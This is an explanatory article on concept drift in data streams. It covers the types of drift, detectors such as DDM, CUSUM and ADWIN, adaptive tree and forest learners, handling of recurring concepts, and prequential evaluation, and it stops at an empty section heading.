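# Concept drift in data streams: how adaptive models are evaluated, and why realistic datasets are scarce

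## What is concept drift?

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a predictive model works on. The model learns from past examples, so its predictions stay accurate only while new examples follow the same patterns. For example, a bank might train a model on last year's card payments to detect fraud. This year, its customers start paying with a mobile wallet, so honest payments look different, and fraudsters change their methods after noticing which payments the bank blocks. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes both changes in electronic payment systems, along with ageing industrial machines and patients whose health changes over the years.

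The bank's model works on a data stream, which is an ordered, possibly endless sequence of examples that arrive one by one or in small batches. Each example consists of inputs, written X (the amount, place and time of a payment), and a label, written Y (fraud or honest), which the model has to predict and the bank learns only afterwards. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) name three constraints that distinguish streams from ordinary machine learning, where the whole dataset is available before training starts. Memory is finite, so it can hold only a small part of the stream. Time is limited, because the model must make each prediction before more examples pile up. The distribution of the data may also change, making old examples irrelevant or even harmful. Limits on memory and time force a model to rely on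 summaries of the past, such as samples or histograms. A changing distribution is a deeper problem because unlimited storage would not solve it. A bank that had kept every payment for thirty years would still have to decide which ones are relevant to today's.

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint probability distribution P(X, Y) that holds at a given time, a definition they take from *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013) by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues. The joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of inputs and label, for example to a payment's being large, made at night and fraudulent. Drift has occurred between times t and u if

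P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y).

Older work treated a concept as a fixed set of objects, or as a function that gives each input exactly one label. Webb and colleagues reject both definitions for data streams. Two payments can match in every feature the bank records even though only one is fraudulent, and a probabilistic definition allows identical inputs to have different labels.

### Which part of the distribution changes

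A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the inputs, which a classifier tries to estimate. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is the proportion of each class, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

When P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, statisticians call it covariate shift and stream researchers call it virtual drift. For example, the bank might gain many customers who shop online at night, while each kind of payment stays as risky as before. The best decision for any given payment is then the same as last year. A model may still do worse, because it now has to classify many payments of a kind that was rare in its training data.

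Real drift is a change in P(Y | X). Gama and colleagues give the example of someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles on holiday homes are not. Once she has bought a house and begins to plan a holiday, the articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being so, although the same kinds of articles keep arriving. Because the inputs have not changed, this drift can be detected only from the labels. Real drift may also affect only part of the input space. Webb and colleagues point out that when a new form of fraud appears, the probability of fraud changes for the payments to which it applies, while older forms of fraud may continue as before.

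The other factorisation gives prior shift, in which the class proportions P(Y) change but the distribution of features within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. A small calculation shows why this can still cause harm. Suppose that 50% of frauds and 5% of honest payments are first purchases from an unfamiliar online shop. Fraud then rises from 1% to 10% of all payments, while fraudsters and honest customers otherwise behave as before.

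| Among 10,000 payments | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds with the pattern | 50 | 500 |
| Honest payments with the pattern | 495 | 450 |
| Chance that a payment with the pattern is fraud | about 9% | about 53% |

The pattern is ten times as common among frauds as among honest payments, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of fraud by ten. Odds of 1 to 99 before the change become 10 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 after it become 10 to 9. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the bank should have let a payment with the pattern through before the change and should stop it afterwards. Only the class proportions moved, but P(Y | X) changed as a result, so prior shift of this kind is also real drift. Souza and colleagues make the general point that where classes overlap heavily, a change in their proportions can alter which class is most common in a given region of the inputs.

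The table implies that the error rate of the bank's old rule, which let every payment through, rose from 1% to 10%. The new best rule stops payments with the pattern. It misses 500 frauds and raises 450 false alarms, for an error rate of 9.5%. Adapting to the new concept therefore recovers only half a point of the nine-point rise. No update to a model that sees only this pattern could recover the rest, because the task itself has become harder. The change in the best rule also depends on assuming that both kinds of error cost the same. If a missed fraud cost the bank ten times as much as a false alarm, stopping these payments would already have been the better choice when 9% of them were fraudulent, and the same drift would not change the bank's decision.

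Researchers disagree about how strictly to draw these categories. A scheme by Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012), described by Souza and colleagues, ties each kind of shift to a direction of cause. Covariate shift occurs only where the inputs determine the label, as when a person's movements determine which activity a sensor should report. Prior shift occurs only where the label determines the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt the value of this causal condition, because in most real tasks some inputs cause the label and others are its effects, and because many learning algorithms use only the correlation. The 2012 scheme also treats simultaneous changes in both factors as rare and perhaps impossible to handle. Souza and colleagues see no reason to think them rare, since moving every reading by the same amount is enough to cause one. If a sensor starts to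 read two units too high, for example, both P(X) and the meaning of each reading change.

### Drift and distribution shift

In machine learning more broadly, distribution shift or dataset shift means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. This is often a single change between training and deployment. Drift is the corresponding notion for streams, where the data keep changing. The mathematics of any one change is the same in both cases, but the practical problem differs. After a single shift, an engineer can collect new data and retrain the model, but in a stream the next change may arrive before the engineer has finished collecting data on the last one.

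Terminology for concept drift varies between and within fields. Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama note in *An overview of concept drift applications* that pattern recognition researchers use "covariate shift" and "dataset shift" for what data miners call concept drift, and that the term in signal processing is "non-stationarity". Gama and colleagues count at least four meanings of "virtual drift", including a gap in the training data with no change in the world, and a change in the data that moves the boundary between the classes. A reader comparing two papers on virtual drift may therefore be comparing opposite claims about whether the model needs to change. Below, "virtual drift" means a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, and "real drift" means any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

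### How drift unfolds in time

Researchers also sort drift by its course. Abrupt drift replaces one concept with another at a single moment, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In incremental drift the concept moves through many small intermediate steps: the old sensor wears out and loses accuracy little by little. Gradual drift, in the sense most common in this field, is a rising mixture. Each example comes either from the old concept or from the new one, and the share of the new one grows until the old one has gone; the news reader who drifts from houses to holidays keeps returning to houses for a while. If f is the share of the new concept, rising from 0 to 1, the distribution during the change is

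P_t = (1 − f) P_old + f P_new.

In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns, as when weather and shopping patterns repeat with the seasons. A model that has kept what it learned last winter doesn't have to learn it again.

Gradual and incremental drift can be hard to tell apart. Webb and colleagues call a mixture of old and new concepts "probabilistic" drift and reserve "gradual" for any change made of small steps. They show that the same change can be both probabilistic and incremental. In their example of incremental drift, a bank issues cards with a new type of chip, and new types of fraud become more common until every customer has such a card. Until then, the cards in circulation are a mixture of old and new, so the example also fits the usual definition of gradual drift.

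Such labels leave open how large a change is and how long it takes. Webb and colleagues propose numbers instead. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the concept at its start and the concept at its end; its duration is the time that passes between them. For the distance they use the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions with probabilities p and q over the same outcomes is

H = √( ½ Σ (√p − √q)² ),

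and which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Applied to the fraud example, it gives a magnitude of about 0.16 for the joint distribution. Measured on the inputs alone, the same drift has a magnitude of only 0.05, because the pattern merely becomes somewhat more frequent. Measured on the labels of payments with the pattern, it comes to 0.35. A statement about the size of a drift therefore means little until one knows which distribution its author measured.

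The magnitude of a drift affects how a model should respond. Webb and colleagues suggest that after a small abrupt drift it is probably better to keep the old model and refine it, while after a large one it may be best to start again. Magnitude alone can mislead, so they also measure path length, the sum of all the small distances the concept moves during the drift. Over a full cycle of seasons, for example, the magnitude from one January to the next may be zero, even though the concept changed a great deal during the year before returning to where it started.

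The attempt to define the familiar types of drift exactly also showed that they assume stable concepts before and after a change. "Abrupt" can only mean that the passage from one stable concept to the next takes less than some time limit, which depends on the application. If the distribution never stops changing, a series of small abrupt drifts is hard to tell apart from one long continuous drift. Much of the field's vocabulary suits streams with long stable periods and clear breaks, and it is an open question how many real streams are like that.

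### Drift, noise and outliers

A model can make wrong predictions even when the concept has not changed. Some errors are due to noise. The features a bank records are not enough to predict every payment, so a model will misjudge some of them even under a stable distribution. Other errors come from outliers, which are single anomalous examples, such as a wealthy customer's one-off purchase of a boat. Neither noise nor an outlier calls for a new model, and a model that adapted to every error would get worse. Webb and colleagues use the term "blip drift" for a short run of examples from a different concept. Their example is Cyber Monday, a day of online discounts in the United States when an online shop's sales look unlike those of almost any other day. A model that adapts fully to that day's sales will be wrong the next day unless it can restore its earlier state.

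Recognising drift is difficult in principle as well as in practice, because nobody can observe a distribution directly, only a finite sample, usually a window of recent examples. Souza and colleagues note that the size of the window affects what can be seen, since a wide window can hide distinct concepts and a narrow one may hold too few examples to recognise any. Learning theory also shows that, whatever the window, no algorithm can follow a concept that may change in any way at any time. If a concept flipped at random between "everything is fraud" and "nothing is fraud" after each payment, the stream would be indistinguishable from noise. Adaptation is possible only where concepts last for a while or change slowly.

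Researchers have had to distinguish noise from change since the field began. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, illustrated the problem with a fox that must revise its concept of prey as the rabbit's coat turns from brown to white and back. They tested their program STAGGER on three successive definitions of one concept, which were "small and red", "green or circular", and "medium or large". Its performance fell immediately after each change and then recovered, but considerably more slowly when it had received more than four times as much training on each definition. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced drift to circumstances missing from the learner's data, such as the season in weather records that don't include it. Their FLORA programs kept a window of currently trusted examples and stored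 descriptions of past concepts in case an old context returned. By the time Gama and colleagues surveyed the subject, separate groups had independently developed similar strategies under different names. According to their survey, such a strategy should detect drift as soon as possible, stay robust to noise, and process each example before the next arrives, within a fixed amount of memory.

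## How do models adapt to a changing stream?

Models adapt using one of two basic strategies, which Khan and Sadaoui call passive and active. Under a passive strategy, the model forgets old examples at a steady rate, whether or not anything has changed. Under an active strategy, it learns as usual until a drift detector raises an alarm, and only then discards or rebuilds part of what it has learned. A bank's strategy is passive if it retrains its fraud model every Monday on the last three months of payments, and active if it retrains only when the model's error rate exceeds some limit.

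### Forgetting at a steady rate

The simplest way to forget is a sliding window. The model learns from the latest w examples, and each new example pushes out the oldest. Periodic retraining is a cheaper version, in which the bank refreshes the model only at intervals and accepts that it may be a full interval out of date. A third method keeps every example but lets its weight decay. For a running average m of some quantity x, such as the share of payments that are fraudulent, the rule is

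m_t = (1 − γ) m_(t−1) + γ x_t,

where γ is a small number that sets the speed of forgetting. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, used γ = 0.01 in one of their learners. An example then loses half its weight by the time 69 newer ones have arrived, and the average fluctuates about as much as a plain average over the last 199 examples.

Each of these methods requires a choice of how fast to forget old data. Suppose the bank estimates the share p of frauds among payments of a certain kind from the last w such payments. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/w). If p is 10%, that is 3 percentage points for a window of 100 payments and 0.3 points for a window of 10,000. But if the true share jumps, the short window still contains old payments until 100 new ones have arrived, and the long window until 10,000 have.

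For a share that rises steadily by r per payment, the average over the window lags behind the truth by about rw/2. The expected squared error is then roughly

p(1 − p)/w + (rw/2)²,

which is smallest at w = (2p(1 − p)/r²)^(1/3). With p near 10% and rising by one percentage point every 100 payments, the best window holds about 260 payments. If the rise is ten times slower, the best window holds about 1,200. The right length depends on the speed of the drift, which the bank does not know in advance and which may itself change.

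Bifet and Gavaldà found the same dependence in a complete learner when they ran CVFDT, a decision tree learner with a fixed window, on an artificial stream called SEA. The label in SEA depends on whether two features add up to less than a threshold, which changes from time to time. About 10% of the labels were noise.

| Window length | Change every 1,000 examples | Change every 10,000 | Change every 100,000 |
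|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.47% error | 15.71% | 15.81% |
| 10,000 | 17.03% | 17.12% | 14.80% |
| 100,000 | 16.97% | 17.15% | 17.09% |

In the two slower streams, the best window was a tenth as long as the interval between changes. In the fastest stream, the shortest window, 1,000 examples, did worst. It nearly always contained a mixture of two concepts, with few examples of either. Models trained on the longer windows probably learned a compromise between all the concepts, which differ only moderately in SEA. So fast drift does not always call for a short window. In *Efficient Data Stream Classification via Probabilistic Adaptive Windows*, Bifet, Read and colleagues partly avoid the choice between short and long windows by using one that keeps some older examples alongside the newest.

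### Waiting for an alarm

Active methods try to avoid the choice by forgetting only when there is evidence of change. The detectors below all monitor the sequence of errors e_t, where e_t is 1 if the model misclassified example t and 0 otherwise. They therefore need the true labels, unlike detectors that monitor only the inputs.

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After i examples it computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation,

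s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

While the concept is stable, the error rate of a learning model should fall or level off. DDM therefore stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment at which p_i + s_i was lowest, and compares later values with them:

- it gives a warning when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min;
- it declares drift when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

If p_i + s_i was lowest after 1,000 examples, when the error rate was 0.10, then s_min is about 0.0095 and the two limits are about 0.119 and 0.128. Both limits apply to this sum, so the error rate itself can be about 0.01 lower than the limit when DDM declares drift.

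DDM starts storing incoming examples at the warning level. If the drift level follows, DDM replaces the old model with a new one trained on those examples. If the error rate falls back, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% just after the thousandth example, and errors then arrive exactly at that rate. The warning comes about 50 examples after the change and the alarm about 105 after it, so the new model starts with about 55 examples. Replacing the model is worthwhile after a real change of that size, but after a false alarm the bank would have replaced a model built on 1,000 valid examples with one built on 55.

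DDM is more likely to raise false alarms than its stated confidence levels suggest. Gama and colleagues associate its two limits with 95% and 99% confidence, but those figures apply to a single test. DDM tests after every example, so over a long stream it has many opportunities to cross a limit by chance. In the original experiments, it raised no alarm on a census dataset collected at one point in time, where the concept should have been stable. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one dataset.

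A later variant, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), measures the distance between successive errors instead of counting them. It adds twice the standard deviation of these distances to their average, warns when the sum falls below 95% of its highest value so far, and declares drift below 90%. Khan and Sadaoui consider it better than DDM for gradual changes of moderate speed and worse for sudden ones, and note that it is more sensitive to noise.

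CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence of change and does not average over the past. In the form that Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, apply to errors, it computes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − p_0 − δ)

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold λ. Here p_0 is the normal error rate and δ is a small tolerance. In a stable stream the sum loses δ per example on average, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero, so it stays low. When the error rate rises by Δe, the sum gains Δe − δ per example, and the expected delay before the alarm is about λ/(Δe − δ). Raising λ delays the alarm in proportion, but the expected time until a false alarm grows exponentially with λ.

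The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that does not need to know p_0, because it compares each error with the average error so far, ē_t. It accumulates

m_t = Σ (e_i − ē_i − δ), summed over i = 1, …, t,

and raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than λ. The drawback is that the average also rises after a drift, so each further error adds a little less evidence. A slow drift can carry the average along with it.

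ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, brings back the window but lets the data set its length. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep the longest window whose contents are consistent with a constant mean. After a new value arrives, ADWIN considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with n_0 values and a newer part with n_1. If the means of the two parts differ by at least

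ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) ln(4n/α) ), with m = 1/(1/n_0 + 1/n_1) and n = n_0 + n_1,

it drops the older part and repeats the test on what remains. The number α is the accepted risk of a false alarm; the original paper writes it δ. In their later paper on trees, Bifet and Gavaldà print m twice as large, which would lower the bar by a factor of about 1.4, so anyone implementing ADWIN should use the original definition.

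The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean. It gives two guarantees. If the mean has not changed, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at any given step is at most α. If the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − α. The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so α = 0.01 would permit 10,000 false alarms in a million examples, although the true number is usually far lower because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. Testing every split of a long window would be slow, so ADWIN stores the window as a compressed summary whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

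The three detectors respond differently when the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. The delays below assume that errors arrive exactly at the expected rate.

| Detector and setting | Delay after 1,000 stable examples | Delay after 10,000 stable examples |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | about 105 | about 310 |
| CUSUM (δ = 0.01, λ = 25) | about 130 | about 130 |
| ADWIN (α = 0.01) | about 195 | about 195 |

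DDM's delay triples because DDM averages the error rate over the whole period since the last alarm, and the additional 9,000 old examples dilute the new ones. CUSUM starts from near zero, and ADWIN evaluates the newer examples separately, so a long stable period does not noticeably slow either of them. The table does not rank the detectors, since a lower λ or a higher α would shorten a delay but cause more false alarms. In each case, the outdated model processes a hundred or more examples of the new concept before the detector raises an alarm. Smaller or slower changes take longer to detect. By the CUSUM formula, a rise in the error rate of two percentage points instead of twenty would take about 2,500 examples.

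### Trees that replace their branches

DDM treats the model as a black box and rebuilds all of it. This is wasteful when drift affects only part of the input space, such as when a new form of fraud appears while the older forms continue. Decision trees allow more selective updates because each branch covers its own region of the input space.

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests, such as whether a payment exceeds 500 dollars, until the example reaches a leaf with a prediction. Ordinary tree learners choose these tests by going over the whole dataset repeatedly, which a stream does not permit. The Hoeffding tree, invented by Domingos and Hulten, grows from a single leaf instead. Each leaf counts how often each feature value occurs with each label. From these counts the learner computes the information gain G of every possible test, which is the amount by which the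 test would reduce uncertainty about the label. The leaf splits when

G(best) − G(second best) > ε, with ε = √( R² ln(1/α)/(2n) ),

where n is the number of examples the leaf has seen, R is the range of G (1 for two classes, with uncertainty in bits), and α is the accepted risk of choosing the wrong test. If α is 0.0001 and the best test leads by 0.05, the leaf must see about 1,840 examples before it splits. When two tests are equally good, the lead never exceeds ε, and Bifet and Gavaldà had to add a rule that forces a split. They also cite a theorem that the result is, in the long run, nearly the same tree that a learner with unlimited data would build. Strictly, Hoeffding's bound applies to averages of independent observations, and information gain is not such an average, so the splitting rule is better understood as a well-motivated heuristic.

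The theorem assumes that the concept never changes. A Hoeffding tree cannot undo a split or discard old counts from its leaves. After a drift, it can only add new examples to those counts and grow more splits below tests that may no longer be useful. CVFDT, the learner in the table of window lengths, was the first remedy. It subtracts the counts of examples that leave its window and re-examines its tests on a schedule that is in effect a guess about how fast the concept changes. By default, it checks after every 10,000 examples whether each test is still the best at its node. If one is not, CVFDT grows an alternate subtree on the next 9,000 examples and compares its accuracy with that of the old one on the following 1,000.

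The Hoeffding adaptive tree, which Bifet and Gavaldà derived from it, replaces the fixed numbers with change detectors. Its main version replaces the plain counters at every node with ADWIN instances, so each count covers only the part of the past that still appears relevant. When a detector at a node signals a change, the tree starts an alternate subtree there. Both subtrees then learn from every example that reaches the node, and the new one takes over once it is more accurate. On the SEA stream, the tree had error rates of 16.86%, 15.39% and 14.73% at the three speeds of change, slightly below the best fixed window at each speed, without being given the speed. It took about four times as long to run as CVFDT.

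The accuracy check also limits the harm from false alarms. If noise triggers a detector, the tree uses time and memory on an alternate subtree that never becomes more accurate, but the old subtree keeps making the predictions. The check adds to the delay after a real drift, since the new subtree must first overtake the old one. Bifet and Gavaldà prove that if a long enough stable period follows an abrupt change, the tree will with high probability grow the same replacement that a new Hoeffding tree would have grown from the new data alone. The theorem is of little use for a stream that never stabilizes.

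### Forests with and without detectors

An ensemble combines the votes of several models. The adaptive random forest is an ensemble of Hoeffding trees. Each tree gives every training example a random weight, which makes the trees differ. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest starts a background tree, which learns from the stream but does not vote. If the detector confirms the drift, the background tree immediately replaces the old one. Khan and Sadaoui list this forest among the passive methods, but it replaces a tree only after a detector signals drift, so it combines the passive and active strategies.

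Because the forest has several detectors, it starts to react as soon as the fastest one detects the drift. In experiments by Minato and colleagues, a forest of ten trees made its first replacement, on average, at least four times sooner than a single Hoeffding adaptive tree reacted after a moderate drift, and about eight times sooner after a strong one.

The same experiments cast doubt on how much the replacements contribute to recovery. Minato and colleagues moved the boundary between two classes in an artificial stream and replayed what followed, first with the forest completely frozen, then with the existing trees learning but no replacements, then with one replacement, and finally with all of them. Ordinary learning in the leaves of the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the excess error that the full forest removed, and the first replacement for 0.71%. This imbalance is partly due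 to the order of the steps, because leaf learning came first and its share includes any error that replacements could have removed equally well. The streams were also simple, with two informative features and a single abrupt change. Even so, the result suggests that a forest can recover from some abrupt drifts with hardly any help from its detectors.

Replacements can also do harm, because an adaptive random forest swaps in the background tree without checking whether it is better. In the forest that Minato and colleagues examined, each detector ran its test after every example, and chance fluctuations caused a swap roughly once in 170 examples even when the concept was stable. Each of these swaps replaces a tree trained on many examples with one trained on few, which causes a short burst of errors.

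When a model adapts quickly, people who monitor it from outside may not learn that a drift has occurred. Suppose the bank runs an adaptive random forest and uses CUSUM to tell its staff when fraud patterns have changed. CUSUM signals a change only after many additional errors have accumulated, and the forest may recover before they reach the threshold, λ. With λ at 50, CUSUM detected none of 100 drifts that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points. When Minato and colleagues blocked all tree replacements, it detected 49. With λ at 25, it missed only 8% of drifts of that size but 96% of drifts that raised the error rate by 50 points, because the forest recovered from the larger drifts even faster.

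The aggregated Mondrian forest has no drift detector. It chooses its splits at random, favouring features whose values are widely spread, and ignores the labels. A change in P(Y | X) therefore cannot make its splits obsolete, as it can with a Hoeffding tree. Labels affect only the predictions. Each tree predicts by averaging over all its pruned versions, from the root alone to the fully grown tree, and gives more weight to versions that predicted earlier examples well. The forest learns from every new example and, without a detector, cannot raise false alarms, but its standard form has no rule for dropping old examples.

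How quickly a Mondrian forest recovers from drift depends on how soon new examples outnumber old ones. If a region of a tree has counted 900 legitimate payments and 100 frauds, and every new payment there is fraudulent, about 800 more must arrive before frauds are the majority, unless the tree splits the region first. An adaptive random forest could have replaced the tree by then. In a stable stream, the Mondrian forest has the advantage because it keeps everything it has learned, which still applies, and never replaces a tree with one trained on fewer examples.

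### When an old concept returns

Windows, decaying weights and replaced trees all discard old knowledge, either gradually or all at once. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning*, use the term catastrophic forgetting for a model's loss of earlier knowledge when it takes in new information. This loss is most wasteful under recurring drift. For example, a shopping season may end before the model has relearned its patterns.

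The usual remedy for recurring drift is to keep a pool of old models. *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams*, by Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, surveys more than twenty methods for recurring drift, many of which keep such a pool. Typically, when a detector signals drift, the method checks whether recent examples match an earlier concept. If they do, it reuses the stored model; otherwise, it trains a new one.

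The methods differ in how they recognise an old concept. RCD stores a sample of the training data with each model and uses a statistical test to decide whether recent data come from the same distribution. If the test covers only the inputs, it cannot distinguish two concepts that differ only in P(Y | X), such as the interests of the news reader before and after she bought her house. The Concept Profiling Framework instead treats two models as equivalent if they make similar predictions over a stretch of the stream, and chooses the stored model that is most accurate on a buffer of recent examples. It can distinguish such concepts, but it requires labels, and its fixed buffer size makes it slow to react. According to Gunasekara and colleagues, the framework works very well on artificial streams with clear recurrences but does not outperform RCD on real ones.

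Bringing back the wrong model is also a risk. A concept may return only in part, or in a slightly different form each time, as fashions change from one winter to the next. An extended version of the framework therefore trains two candidates after each alarm, a new model and a copy of a stored one, and keeps the more accurate one. Training a copy leaves the original intact in case the older form of the concept returns.

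Some ensembles reuse old knowledge without a drift detector. Learn++.NSE trains a new classifier on each batch of data and combines all of them in a weighted vote. Classifiers from last winter carry little weight in summer, when they perform badly, and should regain it when winter conditions return. The ensemble doesn't depend on detecting the change, but it needs a labelled batch from the returning concept before it can adjust the weights. Storage is also a difficulty, so some methods limit the number of stored concepts and models, others merge similar concepts, and the Concept Profiling Framework deletes models that it rarely reuses. These limits reintroduce some forgetting, because the model for a rare event, such as a financial crisis, may be among the first deleted.

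Where changes follow a pattern, a method can try to predict them. MM-PRec trains a second model to forecast when the next drift will occur and which stored concept will suit it, but this takes considerable additional computation. ProSeed uses the timing of earlier changes to make a detector more sensitive when a new one is due. Gunasekara and colleagues report that it outperformed purely reactive detectors on streams whose changes follow a recurring pattern. Seasonal changes follow such a pattern, but changes in fraud may not if fraudsters switch methods whenever the bank blocks them.

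## How is an adaptive model scored?

A bank choosing between a sliding window, DDM and an adaptive random forest wants to know which would make the fewest mistakes on its payments. In ordinary machine learning, it would use cross-validation, which could mean shuffling the data, splitting them into ten parts, and testing the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, point out that cross-validation suits limited datasets of independent examples from a fixed distribution. It therefore doesn't suit a stream with drift, whose distribution changes over time.

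Shuffling can make the score too high, because the model trains on some of April's payments before it classifies March's. It can also make the score too low, because it mixes the concepts. Suppose that each of the three STAGGER definitions holds for a third of the stream, and that every combination of three colours, three shapes and three sizes is equally common. Of the 27 combinations, 25 change their label at some point. After shuffling, even the best possible rule is wrong 31% of the time, although none of the definitions contains noise. A model that meets the examples in order can do much better. *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (De Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) reports 94.7% accuracy on such a stream for a Hoeffding tree that was simply restarted at random moments.

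### Test first, then train

A holdout test preserves the order of the stream. At regular intervals, the evaluator tests the current model on a set of reserved examples. These must come from the current concept, which is easy when a program generates the stream, because it can produce more examples at any time. In a real stream, reserved examples go out of date, and the model cannot learn from the fresh ones set aside to replace them.

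In prequential (short for "predictive sequential") evaluation, also called test-then-train, the model predicts each example's label, the evaluator records whether the prediction was right, and the model then trains on that example. If some labels never arrive, the evaluator can score the predictions whose labels do arrive. The usual form assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction, but in many applications it doesn't.

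The result is a sequence of losses L_1, L_2, …, each 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The simplest summary is the cumulative average,

P_t = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_t)/t.

A sliding window averages only the latest w losses. A fading factor α, slightly below 1, keeps all of them but gives older ones less weight:

S_t = L_t + α S_(t−1), N_t = 1 + α N_(t−1), P_t = S_t/N_t.

N_t counts the examples with the same decaying weights as S_t, so S_t/N_t is a weighted average of the losses. With α = 0.999, N_t approaches 1/(1 − α) = 1,000. The evaluator stores only S and N, whereas a window requires storing the last w losses. The documentation for *PrequentialEvaluator* in ADLStream, a stream-learning library, gives the same formula and also allows testing on chunks of several examples.

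A stream of twelve examples, in which the concept changes after the eighth, shows how the three averages differ. The model misclassifies only example 3 before the change, and examples 9, 10 and 12 after it.

| After example | Loss | Cumulative error | Window of 4 | Fading, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| 9 | 1 | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 11 | 0 | 27% | 50% | 35% |
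| 12 | 1 | 33% | 75% | 49% |

The model has misclassified three of the last four examples, but its cumulative error is only 33%. The longer the stream, the less recent errors change the cumulative average. If a model has an error rate of 10% over 10,000 examples and 40% over the next 500, its cumulative error rises only to 11.4%. The error over a sliding window of the last 500 examples is 40%, and the error with a fading factor of 0.998 is about 29%.

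The cumulative error can even fall while the model is getting worse. Suppose a model has an error rate of 30% over its first 2,000 examples, while it is still learning, and 10% over the next 2,000. Its cumulative error is then 20%. If drift now raises the error rate to 18%, the cumulative error keeps falling, because 18% is still below the average. Gama and colleagues therefore recommend measuring error with a window or a fading factor. They prove that all three averages approach the lowest possible error if the distribution never changes, the learner itself approaches that error, and the window is large enough. Strictly speaking, an average with a fixed window or fading factor keeps fluctuating around that limit.

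An average over a short window is noisy because it includes few losses. Gama and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that it takes 18,444 losses for the average to lie within one percentage point of its expected value with 95% probability. For a stream of 1,600 examples, the same bound allows a deviation of 3.4 points. The bound is loose and assumes independent losses. Comparing two models example by example gives a more precise result than comparing their averages. McNemar's test does this by counting only the examples that exactly one of the two models misclassified, and Gama and colleagues adapt it to streams by giving older disagreements less weight.

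### One order, one start, one choice of settings

A prequential run goes through the stream once, in one order. If the only large drift comes just after a model has replaced its trees, the model may do badly through bad luck, which cannot be detected from the score. Žliobaitė (2013), in *Controlled permutations for testing adaptive learning models*, argues that such a test measures how well a model adapts to one fixed arrangement of changes, although the aim is to predict how it will cope with unexpected changes.

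Her remedy is to run the test on several reordered versions of the same data. She restricts how far each version can depart from the original order, because a random permutation would spread all the concepts evenly over time and leave nothing to adapt to. The restrictions come with theoretical guarantees that the local distributions survive. The code for an earlier paper, *Controlled Permutations for Testing Adaptive Classifiers* (2011), contains separate permutations for the time, the speed and the shape of changes. In the bank's case, a new kind of fraud that spread within a few days in June might appear in April in one version, or spread over several weeks in another. If one model beats another in the original order but loses in half of the reordered versions, the bank has little reason to prefer it. These versions contain only the original payments, so they cannot test a model on a kind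 of fraud that never occurred in the data.

The score also depends on when scoring starts. With a cold start, the evaluator counts predictions from the first example, before the model has learned anything, whereas a warm start lets the model train on an initial stretch that is not scored. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared the two for random forests retrained at intervals on all the data so far. In the cold version, a rule that predicts the most common class made the predictions until the first forest was ready. On Keystroke, a stream of 1,600 typing samples from four people, the warm start raised accuracy from 82.3% to 91.6%. On Ozone, where more than nine days in ten belong to one class, it lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 90.1%, because the most-common-class rule was hard to beat. Across eleven streams, the forest's median rank improved from third to first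 with the warm start. Gower-Winter and colleagues see merit in both conventions, since a cold start also measures how quickly a model learns its first concept. A paper that does not state which start it used omits a choice that can change the ranking.

The evaluator's choice of settings can also affect the result. CVFDT's error on the SEA stream, for example, differed across three window lengths. Someone who tried all three on the test stream and reported only the best result would claim an accuracy that no user could have counted on in advance. Gower-Winter and colleagues avoided this by leaving every method at its default settings, which treats the methods alike but may favour those whose defaults happen to suit the data. *AIBL* (2026), a paper on a learner that classifies by comparison with stored examples, splits a stream of electricity prices by time. The first 5,000 examples initialise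 the model, the next 5,000 are used to choose its settings, and only the remaining 35,312 count towards the score. The settings are therefore chosen using only past data, as they would be in use.

### Speed and memory

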